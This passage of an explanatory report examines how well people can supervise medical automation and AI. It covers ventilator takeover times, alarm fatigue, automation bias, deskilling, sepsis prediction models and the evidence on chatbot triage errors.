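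Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people can attend effectively for only about half an hour to a display that rarely changes. Making the operator keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm has to do the monitoring instead, and then somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. The operator also can't check the computer's decisions as it makes them, because it works faster and takes more factors into account. At best, the operator can judge whether the results look acceptable.

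Taking over from software requires practice. An experienced plant operator brings a process to a new level smoothly with a few adjustments, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. Skills fade without use, so someone who has only watched for years may perform like a novice. Taking over also requires knowing the current situation. Bainbridge notes that manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A nurse who runs to a failing ventilator doesn't have that time, and may not know how the patient responded to the last few changes in oxygen.

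The first supervisors of an automatic system have usually done the work by hand, and Bainbridge warned that later generations would lack their skills. Supervisors of the most successful systems may need the most training, because they get so little practice.

Bainbridge's paper is based on industrial and flight research, and a bedside nurse's work differs from a control-room operator's. The nurse washes and turns the patient, gives drugs and sees things that no sensor measures. The half-hour limit on sustained attention probably matters more for someone watching a bank of screens at a central station.

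### The time condition

Oversight prevents harm only if the supervisor can take over before the harm occurs. Bainbridge made a similar distinction for industrial processes. If a process can run for several minutes while the operator works out what is wrong, manual shutdown is reasonable. If failures develop within seconds, the response must be automatic, and if nobody can make that response reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the process. For failures that develop at intermediate speeds, frequent practice can give the operator more time by making the operator's first responses nearly automatic.

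When a ventilator stops, how quickly the patient is harmed depends mainly on how much oxygen is in their lungs. According to OpenAnesthesia, an educational site for anaesthetists, a healthy adult has more than ten minutes' reserve after breathing pure oxygen but only one or two minutes after breathing ordinary air. Once blood oxygen saturation has fallen to about 90 per cent, it drops by roughly 30 percentage points a minute. It therefore reaches 70 per cent in about 40 seconds, and below that level the patient risks a dangerous heart rhythm, brain injury and death.

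The time before a nurse takes over from a failed machine is the alarm's delay plus the time the nurse needs to reach the patient, diagnose the problem and act. Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues (2017), in *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms*, used cameras to time nurses in a Dutch intensive care unit for newborns, where each infant had a private room. When nurses came within 90 seconds, they took a median of 55 seconds. Suppose the ventilator's alarm takes 10 seconds to sound, the nurse needs 20 seconds to see that the machine has stopped, and disconnecting it and starting to squeeze a breathing bag takes another 20. The takeover then takes 105 seconds, or 50 if the nurse is already in the room.

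The first three rows of the table use times to 90 per cent saturation listed in WikEM's *EBQ:ED Preoxygenation*, a page for emergency doctors, plus the 40 seconds. The last row comes from *Pharyngeal oxygen administration increases the time to serious desaturation at intubation*, an animal experiment that measured the time to 60 per cent saturation.

| Patient when the ventilator stops | Time to harm | To spare, nurse in the room | To spare, nurse elsewhere |
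|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy adult, after pure oxygen | 9 min 20 s | 8 min 30 s | 7 min 35 s |
| Moderately ill adult, after pure oxygen | 6 min 10 s | 5 min 20 s | 4 min 25 s |
| Obese adult, after pure oxygen | 3 min 45 s | 2 min 55 s | 2 min |
| Healthy adult, on ordinary air | 1 min 40 s to 2 min 40 s | 50 s to 1 min 50 s | Up to 55 s, or 5 s too late |
| Animals with injured lungs | 1 min 43 s | 53 s | 2 s too late |

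Most intensive care patients are sicker than those in the first rows and are breathing less than pure oxygen, so the lower rows are the safer guide. OpenAnesthesia warns that some critically ill patients reach a dangerous saturation immediately, even after extra oxygen. Young children also have less time. *Age and the onset of desaturation in apnoeic children* found that in healthy children given oxygen beforehand, saturation began to fall after about 97 seconds in infants and 382 seconds in adolescents.

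The table assumes that the ventilator's own alarm works. If the fault also silences the alarm, the first warning may come from the oxygen monitor once saturation has fallen to 90 per cent. That leaves only about 40 seconds, however much oxygen the patient had at the start. On the same assumptions, a nurse in the room would be 10 seconds late and one elsewhere more than a minute late. A separate missing-breath monitor with its own power supply would restore most of the lost minutes.

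The 55-second journey time is also too low, because it leaves out the slow responses. When no nurse was in the room, one arrived within 90 seconds for only 26 per cent of critical alarms. The odds of a response were about a third as high for ventilator alarms as for low-oxygen alarms, the most common type. But the typical ventilator alarm lasted nine seconds, and nurses checked their handheld devices before deciding whether to go, so they may have been right not to respond to many of these alarms. Nurses were more likely to respond to longer alarms.

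*Barriers to managing clinical alarms in intensive care units* (Diekmann, Fernandes and Oliveira, 2026) reports a mean response time of 2.5 minutes in adult intensive care at a large private hospital in São Paulo. If the supervisor took that long to arrive, the takeover would take 200 seconds, leaving 25 seconds to spare for the obese patient in the table and none for the patients in the last two rows.

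### Several alarms at once

Nurses often look after more than one patient, and *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, a review, notes that they have to choose between alarms that sound together. Suppose three patients' alarms sound at once, one for a stopped ventilator and two for nothing serious. Each unimportant alarm takes 55 seconds to reach and 30 seconds to check. Manual breaths start after 105 seconds if the nurse goes to the ventilator first, after 190 seconds if the nurse goes there second, and after 275 seconds if the nurse goes there third. The obese patient in the table has about 225 seconds, so a nurse who picks the order at random will be too late one time in three.

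A handheld display that shows which ventilator has stopped lets the nurse go to that patient first. It doesn't help when two ventilators stop together, as they might after a power fault or a bad software update. A nurse who starts squeezing a bag has to keep squeezing it, so the other patient must wait for someone else, however quickly the nurse noticed both failures. A spare ventilator at the bedside helps partly by freeing the nurse to leave.

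### The arithmetic of a second check

If a controller makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 patient-days and the supervisor catches 90 per cent of these errors in time, one error gets through every 10,000 patient-days. The supervisor may catch fewer if a faulty sensor causes the errors and the supervisor relies on the same sensor. If the catch rate falls to 30 per cent, one error gets through about every 1,400 patient-days.

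In practice, errors have a mixture of causes. If a shared sensor causes one error in five, and the supervisor catches 30 per cent of those and 90 per cent of the rest, the overall catch rate is 78 per cent (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3). About one error in 4,500 patient-days then reaches the patient, more than twice as many as if the supervisor caught 90 per cent of all errors. Adding a second supervisor who looks at the same screen does little to catch the errors caused by the shared sensor.

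The catch rate also depends on whether the supervisor reaches the patient in time. If a supervising nurse notices 95 per cent of errors but responds in time to only 60 per cent of those, the catch rate is 57 per cent, and one error gets through about every 2,300 patient-days. Perfect noticing would improve this only to one every 2,500. Moving the nurse closer, so that 90 per cent of responses are in time, would improve it to one about every 6,900. In such a unit, adding a nurse to the corridor would help more than improving the alarm display.

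Few hospitals could learn from experience how often their staff catch dangerous errors. A nurse who works 150 twelve-hour shifts a year, always with one patient on the controller, covers 75 patient-days and would meet a dangerous error about once in 13 years. A hospital could stage faults on a simulator, but staff would have to catch 29 in a row to show with 95 per cent confidence that they catch at least 90 per cent. If they caught exactly 90 per cent, the chance of such a run would be 0.9²⁹, or just under 5 per cent. People who know they are being tested are probably more alert than usual, so the result would be closer to an upper limit on what staff catch in ordinary work.

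### Accepting wrong advice

Automation bias most clearly affects people who have to approve what a machine proposes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, a language model. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three cases.

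Reviewers scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each was in. The mean score was 84.9 per cent for physicians given sound advice and 73.3 per cent for those given advice with planted errors, an adjusted difference of 14.0 points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). That difference is averaged over all six cases, so if the planted errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70 per cent of the participants consulted the model, so the loss among those who read the bad advice was probably greater.

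Language models have improved since, but the researchers planted the errors, so the result does not depend on how often the model makes them. A more important limit is that every group used AI. The trial therefore measures how physicians did with wrong advice compared with right advice, and cannot show whether they would have done better alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulated study with 223 health professionals that compared working with and without AI advice. Correct advice helped them greatly, but wrong advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice.

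Experience gives radiologists some protection against being misled by wrong suggestions from software. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent.

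These figures do not carry over directly to practice, because no hospital would keep a product that was wrong 30 per cent of the time. A better product would make fewer wrong suggestions, but doctors would have less reason to check each one. Bainbridge similarly expected plant operators to stop monitoring a system effectively once it had worked acceptably for a long time.

According to Medical Economics, an essay in *JAMA* argued that where AI alone consistently outperforms people, it also outperforms people and AI together, so physicians who oversee it may make care worse. This is a strong argument against requiring a doctor to approve every diagnosis. It is weaker for life support, where supervisors are most useful when the machine can no longer do its job or receives false readings. For example, if a ventilator's tube comes loose, someone has to reconnect it, even if the ventilator normally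 performs better than a nurse.

### Alarm fatigue

*Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* cites about 820 alarms per patient per day in adult intensive care, and reports that more than 80 per cent of alarms need no clinical action. At that rate, an alarm sounds about every 105 seconds for each patient, the length of the whole takeover in the ventilator example. How many of these alarms are false depends largely on how rare emergencies are.

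Researchers often measure alarm fatigue with questionnaires. In *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses*, a survey of 70 nurses at a German university hospital, those who worked more than eight days a month were no more fatigued than those who worked fewer. This is surprising if exposure causes the fatigue, although the sample is too small to rule out a difference. Questionnaires also record how nurses feel about alarms, but patient safety depends on how they respond to them.

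The São Paulo study is the most direct recent measurement of how quickly staff respond to alarms in adult intensive care. In 2024, the researchers watched randomly chosen beds in three units for 84 hours and timed responses with a stopwatch. They excluded alarms that staff had caused by moving the patient or changing an electrode, which left 49. Staff took five minutes or more to answer three of these, which the researchers classed as ignored. One was a ventilator pressure alarm that sounded for 14 minutes. Without these three, the mean response time would have been about 1.9 minutes instead of 2.5.

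The study included only five ventilator alarms, so a single long delay is weak evidence of how often ventilator alarms go unanswered. However, 28 of 33 nurses said frequent false alarms reduced attention or response. Most staff also said they often had to interrupt other work for alarms, usually the care of another patient. Responding promptly to an unimportant alarm can therefore delay another patient's care.

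Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, analysed a much larger dataset, though outside intensive care, of 396,011 monitor alarms from three Swedish emergency departments. The median time to confirm an alarm was 11 seconds for high-severity alarms and 132 seconds for low-severity ones. An extra 128 alarms an hour slowed the median response to high-severity alarms by one second, and an extra 4.8 did the same for low-severity ones. On those figures, 90 more alarms an hour would slow the median response by less than a second for high-severity alarms and by about 19 seconds for low-severity ones.

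This suggests that the alarms staff neglect under pressure are mostly those the monitor marks as minor, which is sensible. The danger is that the monitor may mark a serious alarm as minor. The 11 seconds taken to confirm an alarm also understates the time needed to take over, because staff must still reach the patient and treat the cause. There is even less evidence for ventilators. *Alarm Management in Provisional COVID-19 Intensive Care Units* had to exclude ventilator alarms because transmission errors had corrupted the records.

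### Loss of skill

The best-known study of skill loss from medical AI appeared in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025. It followed endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, after their clinics had introduced software that marks possible polyps on the screen, and looked only at examinations done without the software. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the endoscopists found precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of these examinations before they began using AI routinely and 22.4 per cent afterwards.

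Critics have focused on the study's design, which was observational and compared different patients from different periods. A change in the patients, the doctors' workload or the choice of cases to examine without AI could also have caused the fall in detection. The study is still worrying, because a doctor who finds fewer of these growths leaves more that could turn into cancer.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) is a prospective study from Norway. Thirteen endoscopists carried out 5,013 examinations in three phases: before they had the AI software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

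| Phase | Inexperienced endoscopists | Experienced endoscopists |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 31.9% | 28.3% |
| With AI | 39.5% | 26.7% |
| After AI was removed | 36.3% | 27.2% |

The odds of finding a polyp without AI were about the same in the last phase as in the first. The odds ratio, adjusted for differences between endoscopists but not between patients, was 1.03 for the inexperienced group (95 per cent confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34) and 0.93 for the experienced group (0.76 to 1.12). The fall from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent in the earlier study corresponds to an odds ratio of about 0.73, just outside both intervals. The Norwegian results are therefore hard to reconcile with a loss that large, although the two studies counted different things.

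The results do not rule out a smaller loss, or one that takes years to appear. Every endoscopist went through the phases in the same order, there was no comparison group, and three of the inexperienced endoscopists did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The experienced group found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they may never have come to depend on it.

Nurses' ability to ventilate by hand or choose settings under pressure is likely to fade faster than endoscopists' ability to spot abnormalities. Endoscopists keep examining the bowel while their software runs, whereas an automatic ventilator adjusts the settings by itself. This prediction follows from Bainbridge's reasoning, but confirming it would require a trial in intensive care. Newly trained nurses deserve the most attention in such a trial, because automation may stop them from ever acquiring the skill.

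### Remedies and their evidence

*Improving nurses' alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder* (Topçu, Kiymaç Sari and colleagues, 2026) tested a laminated checklist placed beneath each monitor in an Istanbul intensive care unit for 15 days. The average response time fell from 13 to 10 seconds for the most urgent alarms and from 35.5 to 30.1 seconds for medium-priority alarms. The researchers did not randomise the units, and no urgent alarms occurred in the comparison group. The nurses also knew they were being observed, which may be why even the initial 13-second average was so much shorter than the 2.5 minutes in São Paulo.

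Removing unnecessary alarms probably matters more than saving a few seconds, and a delay before the alarm sounds removes many of them. In the Dutch newborn unit, the alarm sounded after oxygen saturation had been low for 10 seconds, and it typically lasted another 10. Doubling the delay would have silenced about half of the low-oxygen alarms, but the nurse would have learned of every real emergency 10 seconds later. That may be worthwhile for an adult with minutes of oxygen reserve, but a stopped ventilator should trigger an alarm at once. Bainbridge also recommended that automatic systems monitor unusual changes in the variables they control, since the controller can otherwise hide a deterioration until it is too late to correct.

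The main argument for independent sensors is that they could greatly reduce the number of errors reaching patients. In the earlier example, a second sensor that restored the supervisor's catch rate from 30 to 90 per cent would cut those errors to a seventh. Few other changes are likely to help as much. But two sensors will sometimes disagree when neither has failed badly, and each disagreement sets off another alarm. Manufacturers would need to measure how often this happens with patients who move, sweat or have poor circulation.

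Displaying uncertainty has some experimental support. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested it with 72 AI-trained physicians, using six written cases with planted errors in three. Half of the physicians saw a note on ChatGPT-5.1's general accuracy, plus a numerical rating and a traffic-light colour for each case. They scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the recommendations (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

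The researchers derived the ratings from three other language models, which had a good chance of spotting errors deliberately inserted into ChatGPT's answer. The models would be less likely to spot a mistake that all of them tend to make, so the benefit in practice could be smaller. A warning light that depends on the same sensor as the controller has the same weakness. Explanations are less promising than ratings. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that they do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

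Bainbridge suggested that operators maintain their skills by controlling the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or by practising on a simulator if that is impractical. A simple simulator can teach how the process behaves, but operators need a realistic one to practise fast reactions. No simulator can include faults that nobody has foreseen, so Bainbridge thought training for extreme situations should teach general strategies rather than specific responses.

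Short periods of manual control may be acceptable in well-staffed intensive care units, since patients in the ACTiVE trial did about as well with manual as with automatic ventilation. Hand ventilation is better practised on a manikin than on patients. Timing these drills would also show how long staff take to recognise a stopped ventilator and to give the first breath. The earlier calculation used assumed values for both times. The hospital could also use the timings to identify rooms that are too far from the nurses' station.

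Remote monitoring centres can help staff watch patients and notice changes. One of the three São Paulo units had a separate room where a trained nurse or technician constantly watched patients' readings and camera images on large screens and telephoned the bedside staff about any change. The study's overall response times combine this unit with the two that had no such room, so they don't show whether the room helped. A remote watcher could plausibly spot a patient whose oxygen requirement has risen all night. If a ventilator stops, however, the watcher has to telephone someone at the bedside to take over, which adds to the takeover time. Bainbridge's half-hour limit also applies fully to this job, so a centre would need to rotate its staff or give them something to do besides watching.

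### A specialist who is always present

The American Society of Anesthesiologists argued in comments on the FDA's draft guidance that the operating room is a particularly safe place for closed-loop anaesthesia devices, because an anaesthesia provider is always there. It also suggested sorting devices by factors such as how robust their sensors are and how easily a person can observe what the system is doing.

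The argument fits the time condition well. An anaesthetist in the room is already with the patient, has followed them since the start of the operation, and routinely opens airways and ventilates by hand. In the ventilator example, being in the room cuts the takeover time from 105 seconds to 50, and an anaesthetist who was already watching the patient would probably need less. The ASA has an interest in the conclusion because automation could reduce the jobs of the people it represents, but the reasoning does not depend on that interest.

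An anaesthetist who is present may still stop paying attention, because several hours beside a stable patient with controllers that work perfectly are close to the conditions in which Bainbridge expected vigilance to fail. An anaesthetist who relies on the controller in every operation will also get less practice at adjusting the drugs by hand. The ASA's argument is therefore strongest for sudden, obvious failures such as a disconnected tube, and weaker for a slow error that leaves the monitor looking normal.

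## Where current medical AI falls short in emergencies

An anaesthetist supervising a conventional controller can learn its rules and so have some idea of when it will go wrong. Many newer medical programs don't follow fixed rules but learn from data, such as patient records or, for language models, enormous amounts of text. They warn hospital staff about sepsis, advise the public on whether to go to hospital and, in experiments, choose ventilator settings. Learned models often outperform fixed rules on average, but average performance is a poor guide to what a model will do in an emergency.

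### Why learned models are harder to trust

Emergencies often cause distribution shift, a difference between the cases a model was trained on and the cases it is used on. In a surge, a hospital fills with patients of a kind that is rare in the training data, and during a computer outage the latest test results may be missing. Fixed rules can also fail in these conditions, but a doctor can read the rules and notice what they leave out, which is not possible with a learned model.

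A model that copies clinicians can also learn a misleading pattern. *VentAgent* (Hao, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on an experimental ventilator adviser, gives an example. In hospital records, gentle ventilator settings are associated with survival because stable patients tend to receive them. A model trained on those records may then choose gentle settings for a patient who is getting worse, even though the pattern fails for the patients in most danger.

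University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that a widely used sepsis model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, the hospitals that probably had the most use for it.

Because emergencies are rare, developers also have few cases to test a model on. Suppose 100 of 100,000 patient records contain a particular emergency. A model that never predicted it would be right about 99.9 per cent of the records but miss all 100 emergencies. If the developers keep 30 of the 100 cases for testing and the model recognises every one, they can conclude from the 3/n rule only that it probably misses fewer than one in ten.

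Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave several models the same description of an asthma attack 25 times and asked them to choose one of four lettered answers. GPT-5.2 chose emergency care four times and Gemini 3 Flash six times. A fixed rule that gets a case wrong gets it wrong every time, so one test exposes the fault. A model that gets a case wrong once in 20 runs has about a 90 per cent chance of passing if testers run the case twice.

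Testers can account for variation between answers by running each case hundreds of times, which is easy with software. But repeating the same message does not test the effect of small differences in wording. Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, describe two people who sent very similar messages about the symptoms of a bleed around the brain. One was advised to lie down in a dark room, and the other to seek emergency care.

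A model's confidence helps a supervisor decide which answers to check only if it tracks accuracy. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 90 per cent confidence, about nine in ten are right. Distribution shift can make confidence unreliable, because a model may give a high-confidence answer about a patient unlike any in its training data. Fraile Navarro and colleagues add that a language model's stated confidence depends on how the prompt is worded. If wrong answers come with the same confidence as right ones, a busy supervisor will accept them.

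### Why most alerts are false

Even an accurate model gives mostly false alerts when the condition it detects is rare. Suppose 2 per cent of patients have a dangerous condition. A model detects 80 per cent of them (its sensitivity) and raises no alert for 90 per cent of the others (its specificity). Among 10,000 patients, 200 have the condition, and the model flags 160 of them. It also flags 980 of the 9,800 who do not have it. Only 160 of the 1,140 alerts, or 14 per cent, are true.

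| Change to the example | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 160 | 980 | 14% |
| Sensitivity rises to 100% | 200 | 980 | 17% |
| Specificity rises to 99% | 160 | 98 | 62% |
| 10% of patients have the condition | 800 | 900 | 47% |
| 0.2% of patients have the condition | 16 | 998 | 1.6% |

Detecting every patient with the condition barely changes the share of alerts that are correct, because the false alerts come from the much larger group without it. Raising the specificity or testing a higher-risk group helps far more. Public defibrillators benefit from both. When no shock is needed, their software correctly advises against one at least 99.3 per cent of the time, and bystanders normally attach them only to people who have collapsed. If a quarter of the rhythms analysed needed a shock, about 98 per cent of the software's shock recommendations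 would be correct.

An alert that is right 14 per cent of the time can still be useful, because the patients it flags are seven times as likely to have the condition as the average patient. If each check took a nurse five minutes, the hospital would spend about 36 minutes of nursing time to find each patient with the condition, which is worthwhile if early treatment saves lives. But a closed-loop device that treated every flagged patient would treat about six people needlessly for each one who needed it. A person can check each alert before treatment, although frequent false alerts make people less likely to check.

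### Sepsis alerts

Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. It often develops over hours, so staff usually have time to examine a patient after an alert. However, *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research that associates each hour's delay in treatment with a 4 per cent increase in deaths.

Epic, a company that sells electronic record systems, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of it on nearly 40,000 hospital stays. The university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports an area under the curve of 63 per cent, compared with the 76 to 83 per cent that Epic had reported. The area under the curve is the chance that the model gives a random patient with sepsis a higher score than a random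 patient without it, so 50 per cent is no better than guessing. The model flagged nearly one patient in five, and only 12 per cent of those had sepsis. It missed 67 per cent of the patients with sepsis.

The model used antibiotic orders to predict sepsis, which may partly explain the gap. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually already suspects an infection, so an alert based on the order comes too late to help.

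Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The new version did better than the old one at every site, with an area under the curve of 82 to 92 per cent. The researchers set the alert threshold at each site so that the model caught 60 per cent of the sepsis cases they counted.

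| Health system | Patients with sepsis | Score that triggers an alert | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases left out of the test | Median warning before clinicians acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 5.9% | 14 | 13% | 30.1% | 7.1 hours |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 7.1% | 29 | 26% | 15.4% | 3.4 hours |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.7% | 37 | 25% | 9.8% | 1.4 hours |
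| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 35 | 20% | 20.0% | 3.2 hours |

At every site, at least 74 per cent of the patients the model flagged did not have sepsis. The same score also meant different things across sites, partly because each site had adjusted the model. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, the model would have caught fewer than 60 per cent of the hospital's sepsis cases. Each hospital therefore has to test the model on its own patients before choosing a threshold.

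The researchers left out the most urgent cases. Epic had found that its sepsis model's scores in the first hour were unreliable if the patient had no blood count yet, and advised hospitals to ignore them. The researchers therefore excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count, who made up almost a third of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Staff therefore cannot rely on the model for patients who arrive already very ill.

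The warning times are more encouraging, although they cover only the patients the model caught. Wong and colleagues measured the time from the alert to the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, which they took as a sign that a clinician suspected sepsis. A warning several hours before that order could save lives if someone acted on it.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the unadjusted version of Epic's sepsis model on 31,951 hospital stays in the Tufts Medicine system near Boston. Sepsis occurred in 3.3 per cent of the stays. At Epic's suggested threshold of 25, the model had a sensitivity of 62 per cent and a specificity of 87.6 per cent, and 14.5 per cent of the patients it flagged had sepsis. A nurse who read a score of 25 as a 25 per cent risk would therefore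 probably overestimate the danger.

Sensitivity also varied with age, from 35 per cent in patients under 34 to 67 per cent in those over 69. But the older group had far more false alerts, and most alerts in both groups were false.

These figures count each patient once, but the model produces a new score every 15 minutes. When Tuttle and colleagues looked at the scores hour by hour and counted an alert as true only if sepsis followed within eight hours, they found 24 false alerts for every true one. The area under the curve fell from 86 to 62 per cent.

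Many hospitals mute the sepsis model for some hours after an alert to spare staff repeated alerts. In the Tufts data, an eight-hour mute reduced the area under the curve to 53 per cent, which is almost chance. Patients who later develop sepsis often set off an early false alert, and the mute then hides the later, correct one. A better design might let a new alert through if the score rises sharply, though the study did not test this.

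Other sepsis models do somewhat better. *Transforming sepsis management*, a 2025 review, reports that about 27 per cent of alerts from a model called TREWS were true across five hospitals. It also reports 32 to 36 per cent in a pilot of COMPOSER-LLM, which adds information extracted by a language model.

The share of alerts that are correct does not show whether they save lives. *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* examined 14,254 hospital encounters after clinicians could see a model's alerts, and compared the outcomes with those predicted by a statistical model trained on earlier patients. Of these patients, 1.21 per cent died, compared with a predicted 1.82 per cent, and fewer received antibiotics than predicted. If the alerts caused the whole difference, they prevented about one death per 160 encounters. But sepsis was also less common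 in the later period, and other changes in care could have lowered deaths, so a randomised trial would provide much stronger evidence.

### The dispute over ChatGPT Health

Sepsis alerts go to clinicians, who can check them, but a chatbot's advice goes directly to someone who may be deciding whether to call an ambulance. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026 and reported within weeks that about 40 million people a day were using it for health information.

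In February 2026, Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai published the first independent test of ChatGPT Health. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) explains that they wrote 60 scenarios across 21 medical specialties. Three doctors set the correct urgency for each, using guidelines from 56 medical societies. The team tested each scenario in 16 versions, for a total of 960 responses, varying details such as the patient's race, whether the patient had insurance, and whether someone played down the symptoms. ChatGPT Health did well with textbook emergencies such as stroke, but it underestimated the urgency of 52 per cent of the cases that needed emergency care.

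That figure rests on few cases. Fraile Navarro and colleagues examined the published data and found that emergency care was the only accepted answer in just four of the 60 scenarios. The four cover two illnesses, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, each described once with measurements and once with symptoms alone. ChatGPT Health responded to 16 versions of each scenario and rated the urgency too low in 33 of the 64 responses, including 28 of the 32 for asthma but only 5 of the 32 for ketoacidosis. None of the four scenarios involves stroke, so the good results on stroke do not affect the figure.

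The researchers then gave one version of all 60 scenarios to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They used either the original wording or a patient-style version with the same facts, and asked the models to answer with either a letter or prose. The table shows how often the models under-triaged the four emergency scenarios.

| Wording of the case | Answer as a letter | Answer in prose |
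|---|---|---|
| Original | 17% | 35% |
| Patient-style | 21% | 50% |

For ketoacidosis described by symptoms alone, the prose answers typically told the patient to check their glucose and ketones now and be seen that day, and to go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they had no way to check. Two language models, told to score only the main recommendation, often graded this advice as care within 24 to 48 hours. When the models that wrote the prose answers had to answer the same patient-style message with a letter, they chose the emergency department every time.

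Fraile Navarro and colleagues argue that the measured failure rate depends largely on the test format. An earlier version of their paper attributed the failures to format instead of the models' capability, but they withdrew that general claim in the October 2026 version. Each format produced a new set of answers, so a model may have recommended less urgent care when answering in prose than when choosing a letter.

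Answering by letter instead of in prose can either increase or reduce under-triage. In a separate experiment with one asthma case, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in all 25 prose answers but in only four of 25 letter answers. On Ramaswamy's scenarios, answering by letter mostly reduced under-triage. Testers therefore cannot correct for the effect of format by always using the same one.

Ramaswamy's study shows that, early in 2026, ChatGPT Health usually rated one asthma case as less urgent than the three doctors did. It does not show that ChatGPT Health misses half of all emergencies. The study also found a fault in the product's suicide alerts, which the reply does not address. The alerts should direct people at high risk of suicide to a crisis line, but they appeared more reliably in lower-risk cases than when users described how they planned to harm themselves.

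The reply shows that the 52 per cent rate is not stable across models. It does not show that ChatGPT Health is safe, because the researchers could not test the product, which was unavailable in their region. In every format, most answers to the asthma case described by symptoms alone recommended less than emergency care. This is partly a medical disagreement, since the patient could still speak in full sentences after four doses from an inhaler, and the doctor who reviewed the answers did not agree that emergency care was the right label.

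Mount Sinai reports another problem with the asthma case that does not depend on the letter. ChatGPT Health mentioned early signs of respiratory failure in its explanation but still advised waiting. A user who noticed both would have to decide which to believe.

The replication also found that the models did worse when scenarios described only symptoms, which are usually all that someone at home can report. The models gave acceptable prose answers to 73 per cent of these scenarios, compared with 85 per cent of those that included measurements such as laboratory results.

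### When members of the public use the models

Fraile Navarro and colleagues call for tests in which the model can ask questions and get answers. About 60 per cent of the prose answers depended on information the model lacked, and 37 per cent asked the patient something directly. Bean and colleagues had already tested real conversations and found that people with a chatbot did no better than people without one.

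Researchers gave 1,298 adults in the UK written scenarios to act out, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. Each person had to choose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions that might explain the symptoms. They were randomly assigned to use either one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet searches and their own knowledge.

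| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| The models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Fewer than 34.5% | Fewer than 44.2% |

People without a chatbot chose a course of action about as well as people with one, and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition (95 per cent confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). All the groups tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

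The researchers read 30 of the conversations to see what had gone wrong. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out important information, and only seven of those users added more later. The models also made mistakes, including giving an Australian emergency number to someone in the UK. Across all the conversations, the models mentioned a relevant condition about two-thirds of the time or more, but many users left it out of their final answers. A conditional plan such as "go to hospital if your glucose is high" similarly depends on the patient to check their glucose and then go.

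Bean and colleagues also replaced the human participants with patients simulated by a language model. The chatbots scored better with the simulated patients than with real people, and the two sets of results correlated only weakly. Developers who rely on simulated patients may therefore miss failures that occur with real people.

The three models are now several generations old, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. The participants were healthy people playing patients, and someone in real pain might describe it more fully or panic and say less. The study is worth repeating with current models, but it should not be dismissed, because the main failures came from the exchange of information and not from a lack of medical knowledge.

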